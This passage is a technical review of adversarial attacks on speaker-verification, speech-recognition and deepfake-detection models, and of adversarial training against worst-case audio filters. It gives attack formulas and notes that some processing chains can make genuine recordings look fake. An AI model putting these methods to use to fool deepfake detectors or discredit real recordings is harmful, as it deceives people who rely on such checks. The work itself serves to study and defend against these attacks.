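Some ordinary PGD examples do survive playback. In *AdvSV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested examples meant to make four speaker-verification models accept an impostor. They played the examples 30 cm from a phone in a soundproof studio, using three loudspeakers and three phones. Against three of the models, at least 98.7% worked after playback. Against the fourth, RawNet3, the success rate fell from 98.9% to between 17% and 32%, depending on the equipment.

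Wang and colleagues blame the fixed limit of 20 steps, which they think was too low for RawNet3. Another possible reason is that RawNet3 works directly on the waveform, while the other three use MFCCs, which discard phase. If the attack on RawNet3 relied on phase, a room's acoustics could easily disrupt it. The perturbations may also have been loud. The paper gives a step size of 0.004 but doesn't state a limit on the total change, and 20 steps could move a sample by 0.08, forty times the usual limit of 0.002.

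Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a neural network to predict how a recording would sound after playback. Their attack, with a stated budget of 0.01, starts from the predicted version of the recording. It stops when its result fools the speaker model after passing through the network again, or when it runs out of steps. This raised the success rate after real playback by an average of 17.8 percentage points, to at least 33.5%.

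A playback test also needs a control, because a poor recording can cause errors without any attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes one. After playback and re-recording on phones, a speech recogniser had a word error rate of 7.45% on ordinary speech and 78.23% on adversarial speech, so the equipment alone explains few of the errors on adversarial speech.

### Has anyone trained on these examples?

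No published study appears to have adversarially trained an audio classifier on examples that were played aloud and re-recorded. Yakura and Sakuma mention adversarial training only as future work, and Wang and colleagues built a separate detector that learns from genuine speech alone. The closest case is in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey of models that detect spoken command words. Researchers retrained such models on digital FGSM examples, and a related method that adds an adversarial penalty to the loss worked better on distant and noisy speech.

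Developers would need a long time to play new examples aloud throughout training. Playing the 2,700 hours of audio that Jati and colleagues' speaker-recognition model processed would take 112 days. Yakura and Sakuma needed more than 18 hours in a quiet room to test one combination of music and phrase. Simulating the room avoids this delay, but the model's robustness then depends on the simulation's accuracy.

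### Deepfakes that someone has replayed

Playback alone can also fool a detector. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played and re-recorded real and fake speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, without adding any adversarial change. They published the recordings as the ReplayDF dataset. On these recordings, the EER of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. The table gives the percentage of recordings that this detector classified correctly. The last column is for a version that they trained on speech convolved with impulse responses measured in the same setups.

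| Source of the speech | Original file | After playback | After playback, trained with impulse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark (synthesiser) | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS (synthesiser) | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| XTTS v1.1 (synthesiser) | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 (synthesiser) | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Real people | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

Playback made fakes pass as real but hardly affected real speech. Training with the impulse responses lowered the EER to about 11%, a modest gain given that the defender knew the response of every test setup in advance. One likely reason is that an impulse response describes only the linear part of playback and omits background noise and the distortion of a cheap loudspeaker.

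To test whether noise alone could explain the errors, Müller and colleagues also added random noise to the original files at SNRs of 15 to 40 dB. Accuracy on each synthesiser changed by no more than about three points. A detector can therefore stay accurate when noise is added and still fail after playback, which is a reason to doubt that training on small added noise would solve the problem.

Training on real replays helps more when the equipment is familiar. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) trained detectors on speech replayed in 16 setups and tested them on new equipment, a new room and new synthesisers. Their best detector had an EER of 11.86%, against 42.94% for the same network trained on ASVspoof 2019. With familiar equipment and synthesisers, the EER was 0.27%. These figures aren't comparable with those for ReplayDF, because EchoFake counts replayed real speech as an attack.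 A detector can therefore do well on it partly by recognising playback, without telling real voices from synthetic ones.

He and colleagues lowered the EER on the same EchoFake test to 3.05% with a detector that judges separately whether speech is synthetic and whether it is a replay. They also collected about 185,000 replayed fakes in Chinese with 90 pairs of devices. The detector recognised 96.95% of these when only the synthesiser was new, 83.00% when only the devices were new, and 73.75% when both were. None of these detectors had adversarial training in the sense used here, because their training recordings came from ordinary playback, not from a search for the most damaging conditions.

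### A search for the most damaging filter

Dettmer and colleagues did run such a search, using a simple model of what equipment does to sound. Their attack turns each frequency band of a mel spectrogram up or down by a fixed amount for the whole clip, as a microphone with an uneven frequency response would. Write xᵢⱼ for the value in band i at time j, and hᵢ for the gain in band i. The altered value is

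x′ᵢⱼ = hᵢ · xᵢⱼ

The attack starts with every gain at 1, which leaves the sound unchanged. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss for every value in the altered spectrogram and adds up the gradients in each band over time. If the sum is positive, it raises that band's gain by a step α, and if the sum is negative, it lowers the gain by α:

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ ) )

Clipping keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

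As published, this rule isn't quite the gradient with respect to the gain. Changing hᵢ alters loud moments more than quiet ones, so the exact gradient weights each moment by its original value:

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂x′ᵢⱼ

The published sum and the exact gradient can have opposite signs. Suppose a band has one loud moment with a value of 10 and a gradient of −0.1, and one quiet moment with a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.3. The published sum is 0.2, so the attack raises the gain. The exact gradient is −1 + 0.03 = −0.97, so lowering the gain would have done more harm. If the researchers' code follows the published formula, a better attack probably exists, and the true robust accuracies are lower than reported.

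### What the accuracy curves show

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two networks pretrained on a large collection of general sounds. PaSST is a transformer that takes 128 mel bands as input, and CNN14 is a convolutional network that takes 64. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of each network on the datasets ESC-50, SpeechCommands (35 spoken words) and NSynth (about 306,000 notes from musical instruments). This training already included common alterations such as changing the volume, masking parts of the spectrogram and mixing clips.

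These alterations did not protect the networks, whose accuracy dropped on all three datasets even with small budgets. PGD did significantly better than a random search over the same filters in every case except CNN14 on NSynth. Its advantage may have been small, though. If the statistical test compared the five copies in pairs, a significant result only required PGD to win on all five, by any margin.

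They then trained PaSST against the filter attack at ten budgets, from 0.1 to 1.0, with one model per budget and dataset. On all three datasets, these models were more accurate under attack than the ordinary ones, even at the smallest training budgets. Each model's accuracy declined once the test budget exceeded its training budget. Training at 0.3, for example, covers gains between 0.7 and 1.3, but a test at 0.6 includes gains as low as 0.4. Larger training budgets protected better against strong filters but reduced accuracy on clean audio somewhat.

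ESC-50 remained the easiest dataset to attack, which Dettmer and colleagues suggest is because it is small. Each budget had only one model, so small differences between neighbouring curves could be due to chance.

Training on the filter attack's examples worked even though the attack, like Kenansville, stops at the first wrong answer. This suggests that barely misclassified examples can still be useful, although Chen and colleagues suspected that Kenansville examples were too weak to train on. The tasks and attacks differ too much for this result to settle the question.

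The only test condition that the models had not seen in training was a larger attack budget. Dettmer and colleagues tested the trained models only against the filter attack, so the tests do not show whether the robustness carries over to added noise, echoes or recordings from an actual device. They also did not compare these models with models trained on random filters, which would have shown whether the search was worth up to ten times the training time. A later experiment on deepfake detectors made that comparison.

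### How realistic are the filters?

Dettmer and colleagues describe their filters as closer to real conditions than conventional adversarial noise, and in some respects they are. A constant gain in each band preserves a sound's rhythm and is roughly what an audio equaliser applies. Most of the filtered spectrograms should therefore be close to those of possible sounds, which is often not the case when an attack edits every value freely. The researchers say that small filters are hard to notice, but they did no listening test.

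The filters also leave out much of what real microphones and rooms do. They apply a gain that is constant over time, so they can't reproduce the way a room's echoes prolong each sound. The attack adds no noise, distortion or compression. It can also set neighbouring bands to opposite extremes, whereas a microphone's response usually changes smoothly with frequency.

The budget is also hard to match to real devices, because the paper doesn't say whether the spectrogram values represent energy or amplitude, and the same gain is a different number of decibels in each case.

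| Budget ε | Range of gain if values are energy | Range of gain if values are amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 to +0.4 dB | −0.9 to +0.8 dB |
| 0.5 | −3.0 to +1.8 dB | −6.0 to +3.5 dB |
| 0.9 | −10.0 to +2.8 dB | −20.0 to +5.6 dB |
| 1.0 | Silence to +3.0 dB | Silence to +6.0 dB |

A small loudspeaker can easily reproduce bass 20 dB more weakly than speech frequencies. Imitating that difference requires a budget of 0.98 if the gains multiply energy, or 0.82 if they multiply amplitude. At a budget of 0.1, the difference between two bands is always less than 2 dB. The small training budgets, which reduce clean accuracy the least, therefore cover only slight differences between devices. If the network applies the gains after taking the logarithm of the spectrogram, which the paper also leaves open, they don't correspond to an ordinary filter.

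At a budget of 1.0, the attack can set every gain to zero, which erases the clip. No listener could identify an erased sound, so a wrong answer does not show a weakness in the model. Erased clips are all identical, so the model gives the same answer for each, and on ESC-50, which has 50 equally common classes, that answer is right 2% of the time. Any accuracy above 2% at this budget therefore means that the attack missed the all-zero filter on some clips where it would have worked. Dettmer and colleagues acknowledge that neither PGD nor random search finds this filter reliably.

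They propose restricting the attack to filters that match particular devices or rooms. ReplayDF could be a starting point because it includes a measured impulse response for each setup. A researcher could convert these responses into gains per frequency band and check how large a budget the attack needs to cover them. Testing the trained models on sounds replayed through the same setups would show whether training on worst-case filters prepares a model for real equipment.

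### Chains of everyday processing

*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how Resemble AI, which sells speech synthesis and deepfake detection, looks for realistic failures in its own detector by testing it with combinations of ordinary processing such as MP3 compression, background noise, echo and simulated internet calls. Applying three of the roughly 110 available settings in a row gives about 1.3 million combinations per recording, so the search first tries each setting alone and then extends only those that change the detector's score most.

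Proteus discards any result that would no longer be useful to an attacker. It keeps a candidate only if a speech recogniser still transcribes it with a word error rate below 15% and a speaker model still scores the voice as similar. In the published run, 4,847 of 17,405 candidates passed. All of them came from only eight recordings, four real and four fake.

The order of the steps mattered. In one chain, a simulated room raised a real recording's fake score by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, automatic volume control added 0.13, and MP3 compression then added 0.51. This result suggests that testing each kind of processing separately can miss serious failures. Dettmer and colleagues' attack applies a single filter, so it can't find failures of this kind.

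The 100 most effective chains all made real speech look fake. Adding echo and then compressing with the Opus codec moved one real recording's score by 0.99, almost the entire scale. Someone could use this to discredit a genuine recording. In ReplayDF, by contrast, fakes passed as real. Müller led both studies, and each offers a partial explanation. Detectors trained on data in which fakes sound worse than real speech may learn to treat poor quality as a sign of forgery. The Proteus paper suggests that processing can resemble the glitches of early synthesisers. Whether a detector mistakes real speech for fake or fake for real may therefore depend as much on its training data as on the processing. Four real recordings are too few to show how common the problem is.

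Resemble AI applies the most effective chains to both real and fake speech, adds the processed speech to the detector's training data, and then repeats the search on the retrained detector. The paper gives no results from before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how many of the failures this fixed or whether it helped with chains outside the training data. The company also withholds the exact settings of each chain, so others can't repeat the test.

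This retraining is only loosely related to adversarial training, because Proteus finds chains against one version of the detector and reuses them as the detector's weights change. Reusing them makes realistic processing practical, because the search needs no gradients and runs only once per round. But a retrained detector could learn to handle the listed chains and remain vulnerable to slightly different ones, and this wouldn't be discovered until the next search.

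## Deepfake detectors trained against worst-case filters

Ali Alavi's *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* compares worst-case filters with random ones, a comparison missing from Dettmer and colleagues' work. Alavi preregistered two studies, fixing the hypotheses, data and statistical tests in time-stamped files before any test results existed. A later comparison tested whether training on added noise protects against filters.

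### One filter for every fake

PGD works out a new change for each recording. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, instead learned one short filter for each synthesiser and applied it to all of that synthesiser's fakes. For a fake recording x, the filtered version is

y[n] = x[n] + Σₖ v[k] · x[n − k]

where the sum leaves out k = 0. The first term passes the recording through unchanged, and the numbers v[k], called taps, add shifted copies of it. The attacker adjusts the taps with gradients to raise the detector's score for "real", averaged over many fakes. A filter with 257 taps covers about 16 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second.

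Once the attacker has the filter, they can apply it to recordings of any length without computing more gradients, so it can run during a live call. This makes the attack more practical than one that must run PGD on every recording.

Panariello and colleagues tuned filters of seven lengths on half of the fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set and tested the filters on the other half. The table gives the highest EER, in per cent, across the seven lengths. The third detector uses a large pretrained speech model.

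| Detector | No filter | Filter tuned against this detector | Best filter tuned against another detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.71 | 13.87 | 2.35 |
| RawNet2 | 3.29 | 21.95 | 23.93 |
| Pretrained model | 1.01 | 12.30 | 3.63 |

The search probably missed better filters. A filter tuned against AASIST fooled RawNet2 more often than any filter tuned against RawNet2. The longest filter, with 4,097 taps, raised AASIST's EER only to 6.62%, less than the best 513-tap filter did, although setting the extra taps to zero would have matched that filter. A better search should therefore give higher EERs than those in the table.

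Longer filters can also distort the speech. Panariello and colleagues heard reverberation in informal listening tests, and the longest filters distorted the speech so much that it no longer fooled a speaker-verification system. This matters only to a forger who has to fool that system as well as the deepfake detector.

*Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) added distortion to the attack. It raises the waveform to several powers, filters each result separately and adds them together. Squaring a 1,000 Hz tone produces one at 2,000 Hz, a new frequency that an ordinary filter can't create. Engineers use similar models to simulate loudspeakers.

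The Malacopula filter is meant to make a fake sound more like its victim to a speaker-verification system. It is poor at fooling deepfake detectors. The error rate of one detector, AASIST, rose slightly for only two of 13 synthesisers. The filter also lowered automatic estimates of speech quality from around 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2, on a scale where 5 is best.

Both attacks appear in a public competition described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). Seven of the 16 kinds of fake in its evaluation set use Malafide, Malacopula or both. The results from 53 teams, analysed in a second *ASVspoof 5* paper (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), are fairly reassuring. Malafide substantially weakened detectors trained only on the competition's data, but for teams that used large pretrained models, filtered fakes were not much harder to detect than other fakes. Unlike Alavi's attack,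 however, the filters were not tuned against any particular team's detector, because every team received the same recordings.

### A bank of filters that trains with the detector

Alavi's attack takes 1,500 steps to learn a filter, so learning a new one for every training batch would be far too slow. For image classifiers, *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by keeping a single change for all images and improving it by one step per batch while the network trained. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 91.8% accuracy against attacks that add the same change to every image, compared with 86.1% after PGD training. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 93.5% compared with 87.3%. Attacks that add the same change to every image are easier to resist than PGD attacks, which can use a different change for each image.

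*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used one perturbation per class in training and raised accuracy under attack to 94.8%. But the method adds each perturbation only to images of its own class, so a network could in principle learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object.

Alavi keeps eight filters. Four try to make fake speech look real, and four try to make real speech look fake. Each training step works as follows:

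1. Pick a filter at random for each recording, whether the recording is real or fake, and run both the original and the filtered version through the detector.
2. Run one backward pass to get gradients for the detector's weights and the filters' taps.
3. Change the weights to lower the loss.
4. Change each filter to raise the loss, using only recordings of the class it targets.
5. Scale down any filter that exceeds the energy limit.

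The detector can't use the filter to tell real speech from fake, because every filter appears on both. As in free adversarial training, one backward pass computes the gradients for updating both the network and the attack.

With eight filters and 14 recordings per batch, each filter processes fewer than two recordings per step on average, so its gradient is noisy. Alavi therefore averages each filter's gradient over recent steps. In early trials without this averaging, the filters stayed weak. Each filter also has a 0.1% chance of being reset at every step, which keeps the filters varied.

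The detector minimises

L(f(x), y) + L(f(h ∗ x), y) + λ · (1 − cos(e(x), e(h ∗ x)))

where h is the filter and e(x) is the detector's embedding of the recording, a list of 160 numbers. The last part is the consistency term. It is zero when the original and filtered recordings have embeddings that point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. The filters try to increase this term too.

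### How large the filters are

The energy limit is

Σₖ v[k]² ≤ ε

and Alavi tried values of 0.25, 1 and 4. By Parseval's theorem, the sum equals the average of |V(ω)|² over all frequencies, where V is the change that the taps make to the filter's frequency response. If a filter spreads a budget of 0.25 evenly, |V| is 0.5 everywhere. The filter then multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by something between 0.5 and 1.5, or −6.0 to +3.5 dB. With a budget of 1, the range is from silence to +6.0 dB.

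These changes are much larger than the small added noise common in adversarial training. For a sound with equal energy at all frequencies, a filter that uses the full budget of 0.25 adds a component 6 dB quieter than the original. Noise at an SNR of 30 dB has an amplitude about 16 times smaller than that component.

For comparison, Alavi trained detectors with random filters of the same length, generating a new one for each recording and always using the full energy budget. Such filters rarely resemble the worst case, because with 256 adjustable taps, a random filter's component in any given direction, including the most damaging one, is typically only about 1/16 of the filter's norm.

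On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, an epoch took 4.4 minutes with the standard recipe, 6.7 minutes with random filters and 6.9 minutes with worst-case filters. Searching for the worst-case filter added about 3% to the random-filter time, and the rest of the increase over the standard recipe came from processing a filtered copy of each recording. By the K + 1 rule, ten attack steps per batch would have taken up to 48 minutes per epoch.

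### The failed first study

All the detectors combined AASIST with XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model. Alavi fine-tuned every weight on ASVspoof 2019. The standard recipe already included some random filtering and impulsive noise. To save computation, Alavi trained for 10 epochs instead of the usual 100, at a higher learning rate. With this shorter training, the standard detector had an EER of 1.58% on telephone speech, compared with 0.82% for the full recipe.

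Alavi then tuned Malafide filters against each finished detector, using 4,000 fakes, and tested them on other fakes. Unlike Panariello and colleagues, Alavi used the same filter for fakes from every synthesiser, which gives the attacker less freedom. But the attack had no energy limit, unlike the filters used in training. Its random starting taps had a total energy of about 1, four times the smallest training budget. Alavi also averaged results for filters of 257 and 1,025 taps, while training used only 257.

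The first study compared the worst-case detector that had done best on validation data, which had a budget of 4, with the best random-filter detector, which had a budget of 1. The main measure was the mean EER over four tests: ASVspoof 2019 under attack, telephone speech, unfamiliar codecs and unaltered recordings from In-the-Wild.

Training with worst-case filters gave a mean EER of 6.77%, compared with 5.86% for random filters, although the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.71 to +1.51 points. About half of the 0.91-point gap came from unaltered In-the-Wild speech. Three of the four tests had no attack, so this mean mostly reflected ordinary performance. Under attack, the two methods were nearly equal, at 6.92% and 6.73%. The lowest mean of any configuration, 5.16%, came from random filters with the smallest budget and no consistency term.

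Alavi noticed that, on every test set, worst-case training with the consistency term did better with budgets of 0.25 and 1 than with 4. The validation data may have led to the wrong choice of budget, because its attack used fakes from the same six synthesisers as training. But a pattern found by looking through a table of results could be due to chance, so this one needed a new test.

### The second study

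For the second study, Alavi gave both methods the same budgets, 0.25 and 1, and trained five new detectors with each method and budget. Alavi added these to the five from the first study. The main test, new to all of them, was a Malafide attack on In-the-Wild.

Under attack, the EER was 28.7% with worst-case filters and 36.7% with random filters. The table gives the EER with worst-case filters minus the EER with random filters, in percentage points.

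| Test | Detectors per method and budget | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild, attacked | All ten | −8.02 | −10.57 to −4.78 |
| In-the-Wild, attacked | Five new | −7.06 | −8.52 to −5.60 |
| ASVspoof 2019, attacked | Five new | −1.08 | −2.62 to +0.02 |
| Unfamiliar codecs | Five new | +0.79 | +0.52 to +1.14 |
| In-the-Wild, unaltered | Five new | +2.14 | +0.84 to +3.62 |

This is good evidence that the search helped, because Alavi had fixed the prediction and the test in advance. Alavi warns that the intervals tend to be too narrow with five detectors, but worst-case filters did better in nine of the ten pairs. Even so, an EER of 28.7% is far too high for a detector people have to rely on.

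The 2.14-point rise in EER on unaltered In-the-Wild speech is an uncertain estimate. Across all ten pairs, the attack raised the EER by 15.1 points with worst-case filters and 24.1 with random ones, a difference of 8.97 after rounding. The EERs under attack differed by 8.02 points, so the EERs without an attack must have differed by about 0.95. The five older pairs showed almost no rise in EER on unaltered speech with worst-case filters.

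As far as anyone knows, the benefit also depends on the consistency term. Without the term, the two kinds of filter did not differ reliably on ASVspoof 2019 under attack, and Alavi did not test detectors trained without it on attacked In-the-Wild recordings.

The attack was still improving when it stopped. For two of the new pairs, tripling the number of steps raised the EER from 32.3% to 36.1% for detectors trained with worst-case filters and from 38.8% to 41.8% for those trained with random ones. The advantage of worst-case filters shrank only from 6.5 to 5.7 points, so the comparison probably holds, but the error rates from the shorter attack are too low.

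### Resisting the filter or distrusting filtered speech

Malafide alters only fake speech, so a detector could do well against it by giving every filtered recording a lower score. It would then work poorly on phone calls, where the line filters everyone's speech. To check for this, Alavi also applied the attack filter to real speech. The EERs were then almost equal, at 24.7% after training with worst-case filters and 25.5% after training with random ones.

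Alavi concludes that the worst-case detectors don't simply reject filtered audio. That seems right for the extreme case, since a detector that labelled all filtered speech fake couldn't tell real filtered speech from fake. But the check doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which the detector lowers the scores of all filtered recordings by the same amount. This would help when only fakes are filtered and leave the EER unchanged when everything is, which is close to what Alavi found.

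The four filters meant to make real speech look fake should discourage this behaviour, because the detector learns to accept real speech that has passed through them. Comparing the scores of real recordings before and after filtering would show whether it occurs. Either way, the check gives little reason to expect an advantage when real and fake speech pass through the same filter.

### Training on noise and testing on filters

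Alavi also trained detectors with one-step adversarial noise at an SNR of 30 dB, keeping the consistency term. The table shows EERs in per cent, averaged over five detectors for each method. EERs for the filter methods are also averaged over both budgets.

| Training | ASVspoof 2019, attacked | In-the-Wild, attacked | ASVspoof 2019, unaltered | In-the-Wild, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 14.0 | 37.2 | 0.5 | 11.0 |
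| Random filters | 8.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Worst-case filters | 5.1 | 27.8 | 1.5 | 13.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 6.4 | 44.9 | 1.4 | 11.5 |

On ASVspoof 2019, training on noise more than halved the error under a filter attack not used in training. On attacked In-the-Wild recordings, the noise-trained detectors did 7.7 points worse than the standard one (95% interval 1.0 to 14.3). Testing only on ASVspoof 2019 would have suggested that training on noise protects against filters.

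One possible explanation for the poor result on In-the-Wild is that noise at 30 dB never changes a recording as much as these filters do. This doesn't explain why the same training helped on ASVspoof 2019. Those recordings resemble the training data in everything but the synthesisers, so the protection may depend on features of that dataset.

This was a single, untuned version of noise training, which Alavi ran last as an exploratory comparison. It provides little evidence about training on several attacks, as Kawa and colleagues did, or about PGD training, which did much better than one-step training in the speaker experiments.

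The comparison of worst-case filters with the standard recipe is exploratory too. Alavi chose the budgets after seeing results on ASVspoof 2019, so the 5.1% there is optimistic. The five newer detectors averaged 7.4%. On In-the-Wild, four of five detectors showed the improvement under attack, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

Alavi had preregistered one comparison with the standard recipe, using the worst-case detectors from the first study. These detectors cut the EER on ASVspoof 2019 under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, but did worse on every test without an attack. Their mean EER over the first study's four tests was therefore almost the same as the standard detector's.

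On In-the-Wild, worst-case training raised the EER by about 2 points on unaltered recordings and lowered it by about 9 points under attack. If these figures hold, whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common such attacks are. If EERs behaved like ordinary error rates, the training would reduce total mistakes only if attackers filtered more than about 18% of the fakes.

### Choosing when to stop training

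Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the one that does best on validation data. Alavi used validation recordings from ASVspoof 2019, and the fakes among them come from the same six synthesisers as those in the training data. Choosing a checkpoint on these recordings can favour a detector that has learned the quirks of those synthesisers.

After the two studies, Alavi tried another rule for choosing the checkpoint. It averaged the usual validation error, the error on fakes from four synthesisers in the ASVspoof 5 development set, and the error under a short Malafide attack of 200 steps. Alavi measured the result on fakes from the set's other four synthesisers, with different speakers. None of the eight synthesisers appears in ASVspoof 2019.

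The table gives the EER in per cent on the second group of synthesisers, averaged over three detectors. Both filter methods use a budget of 1.

| Training | Attacked, usual rule | Attacked, new rule | Unaltered, usual rule | Unaltered, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 47.4 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| Random filters | 33.7 | 25.2 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| Worst-case filters | 31.7 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
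| Adversarial noise | 33.7 | 22.5 | 14.8 | 7.4 |

With the new rule, the standard detector was about as robust as the one trained on worst-case filters and made half as many errors on unaltered speech. Training on worst-case filters still beat training on random ones by 5.7 points, but random filters were now worse than no extra filters, so this advantage is not enough to justify adversarial training.

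Under the new rule, the average selected checkpoint over 48 training runs fell from epoch 7.1 to epoch 1.6, and for the standard recipe it was 1.0. Earlier checkpoints probably did better because XLS-R already encodes general knowledge of speech, and longer fine-tuning overfits the detector to six synthesisers. At 4.4 minutes per epoch, stopping this early would also save nearly all of the training time, although testing each checkpoint with an attack would use some of the time saved.

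Some of the apparent weakness of noise training against filters may come from training for too long. With the usual rule, noise-trained detectors had an EER of 50.0% under a distorting filter like Malacopula, compared with 29.9% for detectors trained against worst-case filters. With the new rule, the figures were 22.6% and 21.1%. Alavi has not yet repeated the In-the-Wild test with the new rule, so it isn't known how much of the 44.9% would remain.

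Under the usual rule, the effect of the budget on these synthesisers was also the reverse of what Alavi had seen on the test sets. Detectors trained against worst-case filters with a budget of 4 had an EER of 22.9% under attack, much better than the 31.7% with a budget of 1. But the checkpoints chosen for the larger budget were earlier, at epoch 4.3 on average instead of 7.0, so the budget may not have caused the difference.

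Alavi also tested whether the filters need to adapt during training, by training detectors on eight random filters that never changed. With the usual rule, these detectors performed within 0.3 points of those trained on the worst-case bank against Malafide. But they did 10.3 points worse against the distorting filter, and 7.6 points worse against Malafide with the new rule. Reusing a few filters may explain some of the benefit under the usual rule, but searching for worst-case filters seems to help too.

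The checkpoint results are less certain than those of the second study because they come from three detectors per method and were not preregistered. The standard detector's checkpoints also came from a separate 20-epoch run, though its learning rate was nearly the same in the early epochs. The new rule includes a Malafide attack, so it selects checkpoints partly for robustness to the attack used in the final test. The results don't separate this effect from that of unfamiliar synthesisers. Both groups of synthesisers come from ASVspoof 5, so some of the improvement may be specific to that dataset.

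All of Alavi's experiments used one detector design trained on one dataset. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set would be a useful next test because it contains filtered fakes that Alavi did not make. But its filters were not tuned against these detectors, so a new Malafide attack on each early checkpoint would still be needed.
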